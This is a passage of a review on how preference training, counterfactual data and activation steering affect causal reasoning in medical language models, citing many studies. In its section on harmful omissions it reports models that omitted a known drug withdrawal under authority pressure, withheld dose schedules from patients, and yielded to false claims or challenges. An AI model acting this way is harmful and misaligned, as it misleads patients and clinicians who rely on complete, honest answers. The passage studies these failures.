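where ρ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2, a word in a good answer earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely. The KL term penalises distance from the reference model.

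Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, used GRPO to train a model to plan fertility treatment. Their reward compares four of the model's decisions with those that doctors recorded for the same patient:

r = 0.2 × (type of infertility) + 0.3 × (treatment) + 0.3 × (drug protocol) + 0.2 × (starting dose)

A matching decision scores 1. For the dose, a difference of up to 25 units also scores 1, a difference of up to 50 scores 0.5, and anything larger scores 0. Suppose the model writes four plans for one patient:

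| Plan | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four decisions match | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| Only the protocol differs | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| The protocol differs and the dose is 75 units off | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| Only the type of infertility matches | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

This reward does not depend on the explanation. If the plan with a reward of 0.7 contained a false claim about the patient's hormones, training would make that claim more likely. The reward also penalises a sensible protocol that the doctors did not choose.

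A model trained to match doctors' decisions learns at the association level of the causal ladder. It learns what doctors at a given hospital usually do for a certain kind of patient, P(decision | patient), but does not directly learn how the patient would respond to each option, P(outcome | do(treatment)).

### Fertility plans that matched better and convinced less

Liu and colleagues used 8,201 records from one hospital in Sichuan, China. They started with the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B and compared four methods:

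- Supervised fine-tuning on 80% of the records. These contained decisions but no detailed reasoning, so a language model wrote the reasoning, following six cases that two experts had prepared.
- DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model and using 1,678 cases, many of them rare or ones that the model had got wrong. The preferred answer contained the doctors' decisions, and the rejected one was the model's own. No clinician compared the two.
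- GRPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model and using the same cases.
- Guidance in the prompt, which gave the fine-tuned model rules from physicians' decision flowcharts and told it to use them only when unsure.

The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the records, then the average error in the starting dose.

| Decision | Fine-tuning | Guidance in prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
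| Type of infertility | 92.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Treatment (11 options) | 73.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Drug protocol | 63.7 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Average of these three | 76.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.5 | 87.2 | 41.3 | 89.4 |
| All diagnoses correct | 16.1 | 16.1 | 4.6 | 20.3 |
| Error in starting dose (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the best average, but it led fine-tuning by less than half a percentage point. Its gain in choosing the treatment was about 22 of roughly 820 test cases, and Liu and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. They also say they built the set of 1,678 cases by running the fine-tuned model on both the training and test sets. If that set includes any test cases, the scores for DPO and GRPO are too high.

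The average gain was small, but results for individual treatments changed more. The GRPO-trained model chose standard ICSI, the injection of a single sperm into each egg, for 52 of the 96 patients who had received it, compared with 61 for the fine-tuned model. But it correctly identified 10 of the 16 cases in which embryos needed testing for a single-gene disorder, compared with 7 for the fine-tuned model.

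DPO's collapse on diagnosis may have come from how the preference pairs were built, so it is probably not evidence that learning from preferences destroys medical knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two answers in a pair shared so much text that the useful differences were diluted. The choice of rejected answers may also have done harm. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the fine-tuned model had chosen both the right treatment and the right protocol, yet DPO still trained against its answer. Most of the rejected answers probably contained a correct diagnosis too, given how often the fine-tuned model produced one in the test.

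Physicians experienced in reproductive medicine then assessed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They rated the fine-tuned and GRPO models' answers from 1 to 5 on three qualities. They also chose the best answer from among the two models' answers and a third based on the plan that the patient's own doctors had recorded.

| Assessment | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Doctors' recorded plan |
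|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis | 4.04 | 3.99 | – |
| Clinical reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | – |
| Feasibility of treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 | – |
| Irrelevant or invented content | 18.6% | 15.0% | – |
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.7% |

The physicians chose the fine-tuned model's answer almost twice as often as the GRPO model's. Their ratings of the two were much closer, differing by 0.09 for reasoning and 0.12 for feasibility. Both differences were just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.048 and 0.045), and the difference in diagnostic accuracy was not significant. The recorded plans came last, so the physicians may have been responding to how the answers were presented as well as to their medical content.

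Liu and colleagues think the reward explains the result. It scored only final decisions, so GRPO did not reward the model for keeping the step-by-step justification it had learned in fine-tuning. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding a reward for reasoning.

The ratings also can't show whether GRPO weakened the model's reasoning or only its explanations. Fine-tuning produced the more convincing text, but it included irrelevant or invented material slightly more often. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing a fact, such as the hormone level that indicates how many eggs a woman has left, changed the plans, and they ran no tests outside fertility medicine.

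### Scoring the whole reply against physicians' criteria

A reward can cover more than the final decision. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers that ordinary users had already compared. Three physicians then compared each pair. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, and physicians matched the users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. A model trained on users' choices would therefore learn somewhat different preferences from one trained on physicians' choices.

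GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 scoring criteria for each question, and physicians revised them until two agreed. This took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost about $15,000. The team then grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles, organised by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the task. For example, when a problem might be serious, the reply should stay calm, list the next steps in order, and specify when to seek emergency care. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write criteria for another 16,872 questions.

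Lyu and colleagues trained two general models with GRPO. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checked them against the criteria. The table compares the trained models with their parent models. The reasoning and safety scores come from LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark, and the scores in the last column come from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult general requests.

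| Model | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (parent) | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1's draft criteria | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 34.9 |
| Physicians' criteria | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 39.7 |
| Principles, with extra questions | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 30B (parent) | 46.8 | 54.9 | 67.0 | 33.9 |
| Principles, with extra questions | 59.5 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 74.6 |

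Safety improved by 13 to 21 points, but medical reasoning improved by at most 7. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made answers safer and more helpful, and that its gains in multi-step reasoning were not consistently significant.

The criteria may explain this. GPT-5.1 drafted them from instructions that emphasized safety, factual accuracy, uncertainty, completeness and clarity, but did not mention causal or multi-step reasoning. The smaller model's reasoning score did not change with the draft criteria, but rose by 6.9 points with the physicians' revisions. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a developer who wants better reasoning should ask physicians to write criteria for it. In the statin case, a criterion might require the reply to explain why her pain could continue after she stopped the drug.

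In Lyu and colleagues' main comparison, no score fell below the parent model's. But their three benchmarks include no dedicated test of mathematics, logic or causal reasoning, so they did not measure whether those abilities declined. The higher scores on general requests are encouraging, though a model judged those answers and may favour clear, well-organised writing.

Training also usually stopped within 20 updates to the weights, which left little opportunity for forgetting. A longer run with the same criteria could have different effects.

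### Knowing a fact and leaving it out

A model can have the right knowledge and still give a harmful answer. *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* (2026) tested ten leading models on 7,136 medical and legal scenarios in which the demands of users, institutions and professional standards conflicted. In one kind of scenario, a hospital administrator wants to cut costs in a way the medical evidence does not support.

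The models usually followed professional standards when asked for advice, but often failed to when asked to carry out a task with the same content, such as drafting a document. The most common failure was to produce something harmful and omit a relevant fact that was available to the model. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that a drug had been withdrawn from the market. Under pressure from an authority, the model recommended the drug anyway, without mentioning the withdrawal in its answer.

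The model failed to use a fact it had retained. If training had erased the fact, the model could not have written it in its reasoning. The difference between advising and drafting also supports this, since a missing fact would be missing in both. Retrieving the drug's safety notice would probably not have helped, because the model already had the information.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, found a similar pattern when the person asking changed. In one scenario about coming off a drug, Anthropic's Claude Opus gave a psychiatrist schedules for reducing the dose and referred to a specialist manual, but gave a patient no schedule and recommended professional help. The score for harm from omission, where higher is worse, was 0.2 for the psychiatrist and 2.0 for the patient.

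The person asking did not have to be a doctor to get a fuller answer. In a follow-up on five pairs of prompts that had shown large gaps, the person asking was either a professional outside medicine or a layperson with a background in pharmacology. Five of the six models then had omission scores close to zero. These models clearly had the information, though caution may be reasonable when a stranger asks about a risky drug.

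A speaker's authority can also change a model's diagnosis. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a speaker disagreed with the model and proposed a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer in 5.9% of cases when the speaker was a medical student and 16.7% when the speaker was a specialist. Some deference makes sense, since specialists are more often right than students. But the patient's symptoms and test results had not changed, and a model that reasoned well from them should have needed a good argument to change its answer.

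Preference training could teach all of these habits, but these results describe finished general models, so they can't show that it did.

### Alignment and causal reasoning in general models

An early evaluation of general models suggested that alignment might help with causal reasoning. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced CaLM, a benchmark with 21 kinds of causal problem. It tested 28 models in three groups: those with pretraining alone, those with added supervised fine-tuning, and those with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

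The models trained with human feedback had the highest average accuracy on 18 of the 21 kinds of problem. Fine-tuning alone made little difference, with fine-tuned models doing better than pretrained ones on 13. Chen and colleagues concluded that human feedback could modestly improve causal reasoning.

Comparing the human-feedback group with the pretraining-only group gives weak evidence about the effect of human feedback, because the groups contained different models. The human-feedback group included GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the pretraining-only group included OpenAI's ada, which had only 350 million parameters. Llama 2 70B and its chat version were a fair comparison, but the group averages mixed them with 18 other models. All 28 models date from 2020 to 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

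CaLM also included prompts that challenged a model's first answer. Models trained with human feedback often changed their answers in response, even when they had been right. The same training might therefore improve a model's answers to causal questions while making it less likely to keep them when challenged.

A later study compared models more directly. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested whether a model's written reasoning actually determined its answers to maths and logic problems. They replaced the reasoning with random steps, or added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and measured the effect as

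(accuracy before the change − accuracy after it) ÷ accuracy before the change

For example, random steps cut DeepSeek-R1's multiplication accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, a relative effect of 34.1%. If a model relies on its reasoning, random steps should have a large effect and a wrong hint a small one. The table gives average percentages over six tasks.

| Model | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of a wrong hint | Accuracy |
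|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.3 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 32.4 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 30.1 | 19.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | 61.2 | 7.5 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO on maths | 58.7 | 5.5 | 62 |

The DPO model was much less easily misled by a hint than the fine-tuned one. Its answers also depended slightly less on its written reasoning, and its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The results are mixed, with at most a small loss.

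Fu and colleagues are more positive about GRPO with answers that a program can check. They count the tasks on which random reasoning had a significant effect and the hint did not, and this number rose from one to four out of six. But the averages changed little, and a small change can determine whether a task is counted. The hint's effect fell only from 3.1% to 1.9% on one logic test, and it rose from 7.2% to 20.4% on addition.

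GRPO may also work differently in maths and medicine. In a multi-step maths problem, faulty steps usually lead to a wrong answer, so a reward for correct answers indirectly favours sound steps. In the fertility records, 59.6% of patients received standard IVF, so a model could often match the doctors' choice of treatment with poor reasoning or none.

Another limitation is that Fu and colleagues studied what caused the model's answers, not whether the model reasoned correctly about causes in the world. A model could follow its written steps and still mistake an association for a treatment effect.

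### Whether preference training weakens reasoning

These studies don't establish whether clinical preference training weakens causal or conceptual reasoning, because neither Liu and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues gave a causal test to the same model before and after training. They provide better evidence that this training changes how a model expresses its reasoning. GRPO made fertility plans less convincing to physicians, although the plans' decisions matched the records slightly more often. Training on physicians' criteria improved the safety of health advice much more than its reasoning.

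A developer can separate these effects by asking the model about the same medical problem in three ways, before and after preference training. For the woman on the statin, the questions might be:

1. Can an underactive thyroid cause muscle pain in someone who takes a statin?
2. Given her full record, including the thyroid tests, what should her doctor do first?
3. A senior consultant has decided that the statin is to blame. Given the same record, can the model draft a letter that tells her to stop taking it?

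The first question tests what the model knows and the second tests whether it can apply that knowledge to a case, so comparing the answers can distinguish lost knowledge from a weaker ability to apply it. If only the answers to the third question get worse across many such problems, the training has made the model more deferential. The developer could then add a criterion that rewards the model for mentioning the thyroid result in the letter, and repeat the test with new cases.

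## Training a clinical model to reason about causes

Training on ordinary clinical data rewards a model for giving the usual answer. Suppose 100 patients taking statins had aching muscles, and doctors paused the statin for 90 and treated an underactive thyroid in the other 10. A model that always recommends pausing the statin matches 90% of the records without using the thyroid tests. If a developer pairs each patient with a copy who has the opposite thyroid result, the correct advice for the copy changes too. The same model gets only half of these cases right, and training on them pushes it to use the thyroid result.

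The hard part of making such counterfactual training data is getting the new answers right. Language models often fail to write the altered cases correctly, and in the test by Purkayastha and colleagues, only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. The most common failure was a medically reasonable change that left the answer the same. Another 175 attempts changed too much of the case, and 104 restated the new answer without changing any clinical facts.

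### Turning guidelines into counterfactual questions

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned clinical guidelines into small programs that work out the correct answer before and after a change in the facts about a patient. They started with 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, all from US sources. A language model extracted the individual recommendations and rewrote them as decision trees. After automated checks, 2,793 of the trees became Python functions that take facts about a patient and return the recommended action.

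An invented, much simplified rule for the woman on the statin shows how this works. It uses her thyroid test and her level of CK, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged muscle.

| CK level | Thyroid underactive | Thyroid normal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 times normal | Keep the statin and treat the thyroid | Pause the statin |
| More than 10 times normal | Stop the statin and treat the thyroid | Stop the statin |

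If her CK is twice normal and her thyroid is underactive, the function returns "keep the statin and treat the thyroid". A factual question gives the model both facts, and the model has to answer with this recommendation.

A counterfactual question hides one fact and changes another. The model sees that her CK is twice normal and that the recommendation was to keep the statin and treat the thyroid, but it doesn't see her thyroid result. It has to work out the recommendation if her CK had been 12 times normal. The worked answer has three steps:

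1. Abduction: infer the hidden fact. Only an underactive thyroid fits the original recommendation.
2. Intervention: change her CK to 12 times normal and leave her thyroid as it was.
3. Prediction: apply the rule again, which gives "stop the statin and treat the thyroid".

The function determines the answer, and a language model only writes out the steps. Shen and colleagues produced 7,993 altered scenarios this way. The recommendation changed in 7,205 of them, and they discarded the other 788. After balancing the answers, they had 5,028 counterfactual questions and 4,963 factual ones.

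Without the 788 scenarios, every change in the counterfactual examples affects the recommendation, so a model could learn to revise its advice after any edit. In *DiagLoop*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a broader mix. In some cases a different cause changes the diagnosis, while in others they hid or added findings and the diagnosis stayed the same. Their full method beat ordinary fine-tuning on checked cases by 5.4 points on clinical changes that should alter the diagnosis and by 7.2 points on pairs of cases that should have the same diagnosis.

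### Results on medical tests

Shen and colleagues trained two general models, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B. They fine-tuned each on the mixture of factual and counterfactual questions, then trained it with GRPO on the factual questions alone, rewarding the correct recommendation. The table shows the results for the 9B model.

| Test | Parent | MedGuideX | Answers corrected | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
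| MedCaseReasoning (published case reports) | 32.7 | 41.4 | 133 | 55 |
| MedQA | 73.2 | 80.1 | 110 | 22 |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI (acute abdominal pain) | 81.6 | 85.2 | 42 | 6 |
| ER-Reason (emergency diagnoses) | 25.7 | 28.7 | 40 | 10 |
| Average score, or total answers | 53.3 | 58.8 | 325 | 93 |

The larger model's average rose by 5.5 points, which the team reports as a 10.28% relative gain, and the smaller model's rose by 3.9 points. The larger model gained 3.5 correct answers for each one it lost, while the versions that Agha and Anwar fine-tuned on medical questions and cases lost more than they gained.

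Guideline text alone was much less effective. Retrieving relevant guideline passages raised the parent model's average by less than a point, and fine-tuning on the raw text cut its MedQA score to 65.0%. The benefit therefore seems to come from turning the guidelines into questions with checkable answers.

Some of the gain may come from the test conditions. The parent model can reason at length before it answers, but Shen and colleagues switched this mode off and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. MedGuideX was trained under the same limit, so it may have learned to fit its reasoning within it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 48.1% on MedQA in this study, lower than a medical model with 3 billion parameters, which suggests length or format affected some scores.

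The team also chose its training recipe and final checkpoint by performance on MedCaseReasoning and MedQA, the two tests with the largest gains (8.7 and 6.9 points). Scores on the other two tests rose by 3.6 and 3.0 points, which is probably a better guide to what another developer could expect.

Shen and colleagues also trained versions of the model on only factual or only counterfactual questions, to separate their effects. With fine-tuning only, the model trained on a mixture of the two did better on both tests than the models trained on one kind. This is some evidence that counterfactual questions help, although the mixture may also have contained more examples. With reinforcement learning only, training on factual questions worked best.

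Shen and colleagues think factual questions did better there because they resemble the tests more closely. The reward for counterfactual questions may also have been too strict, because it required the model to name the exact hidden fact the team had used, even if other values fitted equally well. For example, the rule might be to stop the statin whenever CK is very high, whatever the thyroid result. A question that started with a very high CK would then give no clue about the thyroid result, so the model could earn the reward only by guessing.

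### What physicians thought of the explanations

Two physicians compared explanations by MedGuideX and GPT-5.0 for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Both physicians reviewed ten of the cases, so there were 40 comparisons in total.

| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5.0 better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete | 36 | 3 | 1 |
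| Clear | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The reported overall win rate of 76.9% excludes ties. With ties included, the physicians preferred MedGuideX in 58% of judgements. Its largest lead was in completeness, which may partly reflect longer answers. The physicians did not rate the parent model's explanations, so the result can't show that the training improved them.

A correct diagnosis can come with faulty reasoning. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a woman had a few inflammatory cells in the gel behind the lens of her eye and no inflammation in the chamber in front of it. MedGuideX reached the right diagnosis but placed the cells in the front chamber.

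### Contrasting sound and faulty reasoning about images

In *MedCausalX*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes both images and text. Their dataset has 89,342 medical images and 267,128 reasoning samples. A sound chain of reasoning goes from a location in the image, to what is abnormal there, to a diagnosis. They made faulty chains by shifting or resizing the box that marks a structure, or by naming an abnormality that does not match the image.

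Each training example contains a faulty chain followed by the correct one, so the model learns to check and revise its first attempt. The team then used DPO to favour correct chains over faulty ones, and GRPO to reward correct answers, the right format and steps that GPT-4o judged to follow from each other. The table gives averages over four sets of questions about medical images. The team also applied MedVLM-R1, another method for training models to reason about medical images, to the same parent model.

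| Model | Accuracy | Diagnostic consistency | Hallucination rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (general model) | 56.9 | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 47.1 |
| MedCausalX | 81.2 | 78.7 | 36.4 |

MedCausalX was only 2.1 points more accurate than MedVLM-R1, but its output included far fewer things that were in neither the image nor the reference answer. That is useful in a radiology model but weak evidence of causal reasoning. Lin and colleagues describe their changes to the data as "proxy interventions" that only approximate real ones.

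The area shared by each faulty box and its original also had to exceed 70% of the total area the two covered, so many of the "wrong" boxes still marked roughly the right place. The model may have learned to locate structures more precisely without learning anything about causes.

The chain of reasoning also follows the order in which a radiologist reads a scan, from the white patch on the X-ray to the diagnosis of pneumonia. This reverses the causal order, since pneumonia causes the patch. Moving a box or changing a label does not show the model what would happen to the patch if a doctor treated the pneumonia.

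The team's own experiments don't isolate the effect of the faulty chains either. Removing the dataset reduced the share of correctly located regions in chest X-ray reports from 81.1% to 41.2%, but it also removed the correct chains. The experiments with the reward do show that a chain of reasoning can be consistent and still lead to the wrong answer. Average accuracy was 68.7% when the team rewarded consistency, as scored by GPT-4o, but not correct answers. It was 73.0% when they rewarded correct answers but not consistency, and 81.2% when they rewarded both.

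### Learning a rule without the mechanism

MedGuideX's counterfactual questions have the same three steps as a question at the top of the causal ladder, but they are about the guideline and not the patient's body. For the invented rule, the recommendation is f(CK, thyroid). Changing the thyroid result to normal while keeping her CK at twice normal gives

f(CK = 2, thyroid = normal) = pause the statin

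This is the right advice for a different patient with those results. It does not predict what would happen if a doctor treated this woman's thyroid, which is a question about

E[CK | do(treat the thyroid)]

An underactive thyroid can itself raise CK, so treatment would probably lower it. Her cholesterol would probably fall too, and she might no longer need the statin. In the training data, every other fact stays fixed when one changes, so the model does not learn these effects from them.

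A model can learn a rule perfectly without learning why it works. Guidelines warn against metformin in severe kidney disease because weak kidneys let the drug build up. If the liver broke metformin down instead, a model that had learned only the rule would still recommend stopping it, because it wouldn't recognise that weak kidneys no longer caused the build-up.

Knowing the rule may be enough for most patients whom a guideline covers. Understanding the mechanism matters more when a patient has several illnesses whose guidelines conflict, or an unusual condition that no guideline mentions.

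DiagLoop allows a partial comparison between training on clinical guidelines and training on physical relations. Zhang and colleagues built their medical cases from guidelines, and they also trained a model to diagnose faults in building equipment, using cases built from physical relations. They say their medical checks enforce what guidelines support, not what is physically necessary. They measured how often every step of the model's reasoning was correct. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on checked cases, the full method raised this share by 11.6 percentage points to 92.0% for equipment and by 5.5 points to 70.2% for patients. Physical relations may be better training material, but the two fields differ in too many other ways to be sure.

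### Whether the skill carries over to other subjects

Neither MedGuideX nor MedCausalX has results on causal tasks outside medicine or on general reasoning. All four of MedGuideX's tests are medical. Lin and colleagues went no further from their training data than unfamiliar kinds of medical image, where MedCausalX averaged 57.4% and the next best model 49.2%. These studies therefore can't show whether the training improved causal reasoning in general or weakened other abilities.

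Research on computer programs gives a better idea of what might transfer. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs that used a hidden number. The models saw one input and its output, and had to work out what a different input would have produced with the same hidden number. If the number is given, a model only has to run the program on the new input, so the question moves down the causal ladder from counterfactual to intervention. Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini, did much worse when the number was hidden.

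The team trained models on programs with simple "if" conditions and tested them on other kinds. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found exactly the right set of answers.

| Test programs | Parent | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer conditions | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
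| "While" loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked reasoning helped most with familiar programs. Reinforcement learning improved every score, and its gains carried over to maths word problems with a hidden quantity, where fine-tuning failed.

MedGuideX used counterfactual questions only in supervised fine-tuning. This recipe gave the best scores on medical diagnosis, but a different one might be better for causal reasoning. A developer could try reinforcement learning on the counterfactual questions again, with a reward that accepts every hidden value consistent with the facts. Vashishtha and colleagues scored their models this way, against the full set of valid answers.

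Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* that testing a model on new questions like those it was trained on can't show whether it has learned to reason or is recalling its training examples. They tested whether training on some causal links helped with others. For example, an underactive thyroid raises cholesterol, and high cholesterol leads to a statin prescription. A developer could train a model on each link and test whether it can connect the thyroid to the prescription, or train it on that overall connection and one link, then test it on the other link. Hüyük and colleagues found that models were much better at joining links they had learned than at working out a missing one.

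### A test that could settle it

A developer would need three models: the parent, a version trained only on factual questions, and a version trained on the same number of questions, some of them counterfactual. Comparing the two trained versions would isolate the effect of the counterfactual questions. The table shows what to expect from the mixed version compared with the factual one.

| Test | If it learned only rules | If it learned to reason about causes |
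|---|---|---|
| New guideline rules, with some edits that should not change the advice | Better | Better |
| Medical mechanisms with one link altered | No better | Better |
| METER and programs with a hidden number | No better | Better |

All three models should also take MMLU Pro to check for a broader loss.

The developer could use the drug questions from Mohan and Karaletsos for the altered mechanisms, and supply the normal mechanism so that memorised pharmacology can't explain a better score.

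In *Physiology as Topology*, Liang and Chen (2026) offer a way to test mechanisms that involve several organs. In one case, a patient has had her gallbladder removed, and bile flowing back into her stomach is damaging its lining. Deleting the link between the bile and the damage should let the stomach start to recover. A model passes only if the right organ changes in the right direction and at the right time. When the researchers described such changes in words, a single general model passed 35.4% of the tests on the digestive system. A version that also had written descriptions of the mechanisms passed 62.1%.

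The people who write the test should not use the same rules as the people who write the training data. Liang and Chen kept these groups separate because a model could otherwise pass by memorising the rules. Clinicians also need to check the answers, and they may not agree. Three independent clinicians reached a majority view on only 78% of Liang and Chen's 78 altered cases, so a developer should leave out cases without an agreed answer.

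## Adapting a general model to clinical use without retraining it

A developer who doesn't change a model's weights avoids catastrophic forgetting and can recover the original model exactly by turning off the clinical adaptation. Starting from a general model also makes sense because the best general models already outperform some clinical products.

The model can still reason worse while the adaptation is on. Every method changes something that affects the answer, such as the prompt, the numbers passed between the network's layers or the choice of the next word. The developer should therefore run METER and the drug-mechanism questions both with the adaptation on and with it off. Few studies of these methods made a similar comparison.

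### How a fixed prompt can lower accuracy

The simplest adaptation is to use a standard prompt for every case. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested MedPrompt, a protocol that combines worked examples, instructions to reason step by step, and repetition of each question with the options in a different order. GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. The study had only 36 cases, about 30% of which supplied the worked examples, and few of its differences were statistically significant.

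Even a short instruction can lower a model's accuracy. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), telling Phi-3 Mini to respond as a practising physician cut its MedQA score from 48.0% to 26.5%.

The best protocol also depends on the model. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) describes a 12-step checklist that hospital experts developed for reading X-rays. MedGemma 4B scored 0.498 with the checklist and 0.524 when it reasoned in free prose, but the checklist worked best for general models after fine-tuning.

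### Steering a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. To find v, a developer runs the model on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, then subtracts the average activations for the incorrect answers from the average activations for the correct ones. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (0.9, 0.2) for correct answers and (0.5, 0.4) for incorrect ones. Then v is (0.4, −0.2), and with α = 1, activations of (0.6, 0.3) become (1.0, 0.1).

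In *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (January 2026), Ray, Kashyap and colleagues use this method in a system called MEDASSESS-X. They dispute the assumption that medically trained models are inherently better, which they call the "specialisation fallacy". MEDASSESS-X has separate vectors for triage, medical literature and advice to patients, each built from 200 examples. A small classifier chooses a vector based on the question.

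Steering raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points in each of nine models tested on 216 true-or-false medical questions. Gemma 3 27B improved from 79% to 84%, and its error rate on safety-critical questions fell from 18% to 11%. Steering more strongly, by raising α from 1.0 to 1.5, lowered average accuracy from 84% to 83% and raised the safety-critical error rate from 11% to 13%.

These results don't show that medical training is unnecessary. The highest score, 85%, came from steering PubMedBERT, a medical model. The study's three medical models date from 2020 to 2022, and none was built from the general models tested, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training. The models also answered only "true" or "false", and Ray and colleagues didn't test causal or general reasoning.

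Another study did measure general ability, with worse results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried 29 ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,273 MedQA test questions, and none reliably improved its score. A vector for "correct" answers in general, built much as in MEDASSESS-X, lowered the model's score by 12.1 points. The same approach lowered its score by 7.0 points on 300 questions from science, maths and engineering subjects.

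Liu suggests that the activations linked to errors overlap with those the model needs to work out an answer, so changing one disturbs the other. The overlap may matter less when the model answers in one word than when it reasons at length. Without steering, taking the most common of ten answers raised the MedQA score by 7.4 points but took ten times the computation.

Steering can also fix some errors while creating others. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 triage cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards, although a simple classifier could distinguish hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly from the model's activations. The best of four steering methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged. Another method,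 tried on a different model, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made that model miss 25 of the 47 it had flagged, which was no better than changing the activations at random.

Other side effects may be harder to notice. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three general models and found that steering one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others on average. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering the model to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough, which could be a poor trade-off in a clinical assistant. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models towards formal logic sharply lowered their scores on tests of factual knowledge.

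### Steering only when a detector fires

A developer can limit these effects by steering only when there is a reason to. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, trained one detector for false claims about a patient's record and another for pressure to agree. Each produces a number g between 0 and 1, which scales its own steering vector:

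h′ = h + α₁g₁v₁ + α₂g₂v₂

If both detectors give zero, the activations don't change.

The team tested MedGemma 1.5 4B with 600 sequences of increasingly insistent false claims about a record. Without steering, the model gave in during 570 of them. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. The general model Gemma 3 12B held out longer in 487 sequences and gave in sooner in 48.

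On ordinary questions, the detectors rarely fired and the answers barely changed. But these questions asked for facts in the record, such as which hospital service was treating the patient, so they couldn't show whether reasoning had weakened. A model can also become too resistant to pressure. In 100 tests where the model's previous answer was wrong and the user asked it to check the record again, the steered MedGemma twice rejected information that the record supported.

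### Adding the difference between two older models

A hospital may have an older clinical model that reasons less well than a new general one but knows how clinicians write. Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, combine the two with a method called cross-architecture proxy tuning (CAPT). It uses the older clinical model and the base model it came from to estimate what clinical training changed, then adds that difference to the new model's scores for the next token:

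s(i) = log p_new(i) + α [log p_clinical(i) − log p_base(i)]

CAPT picks the highest-scoring token from the new model's 20 most likely tokens. The new and older models may split words into tokens differently, so CAPT converts each of the 20 tokens into text and looks up the first matching token in the older models' vocabulary.

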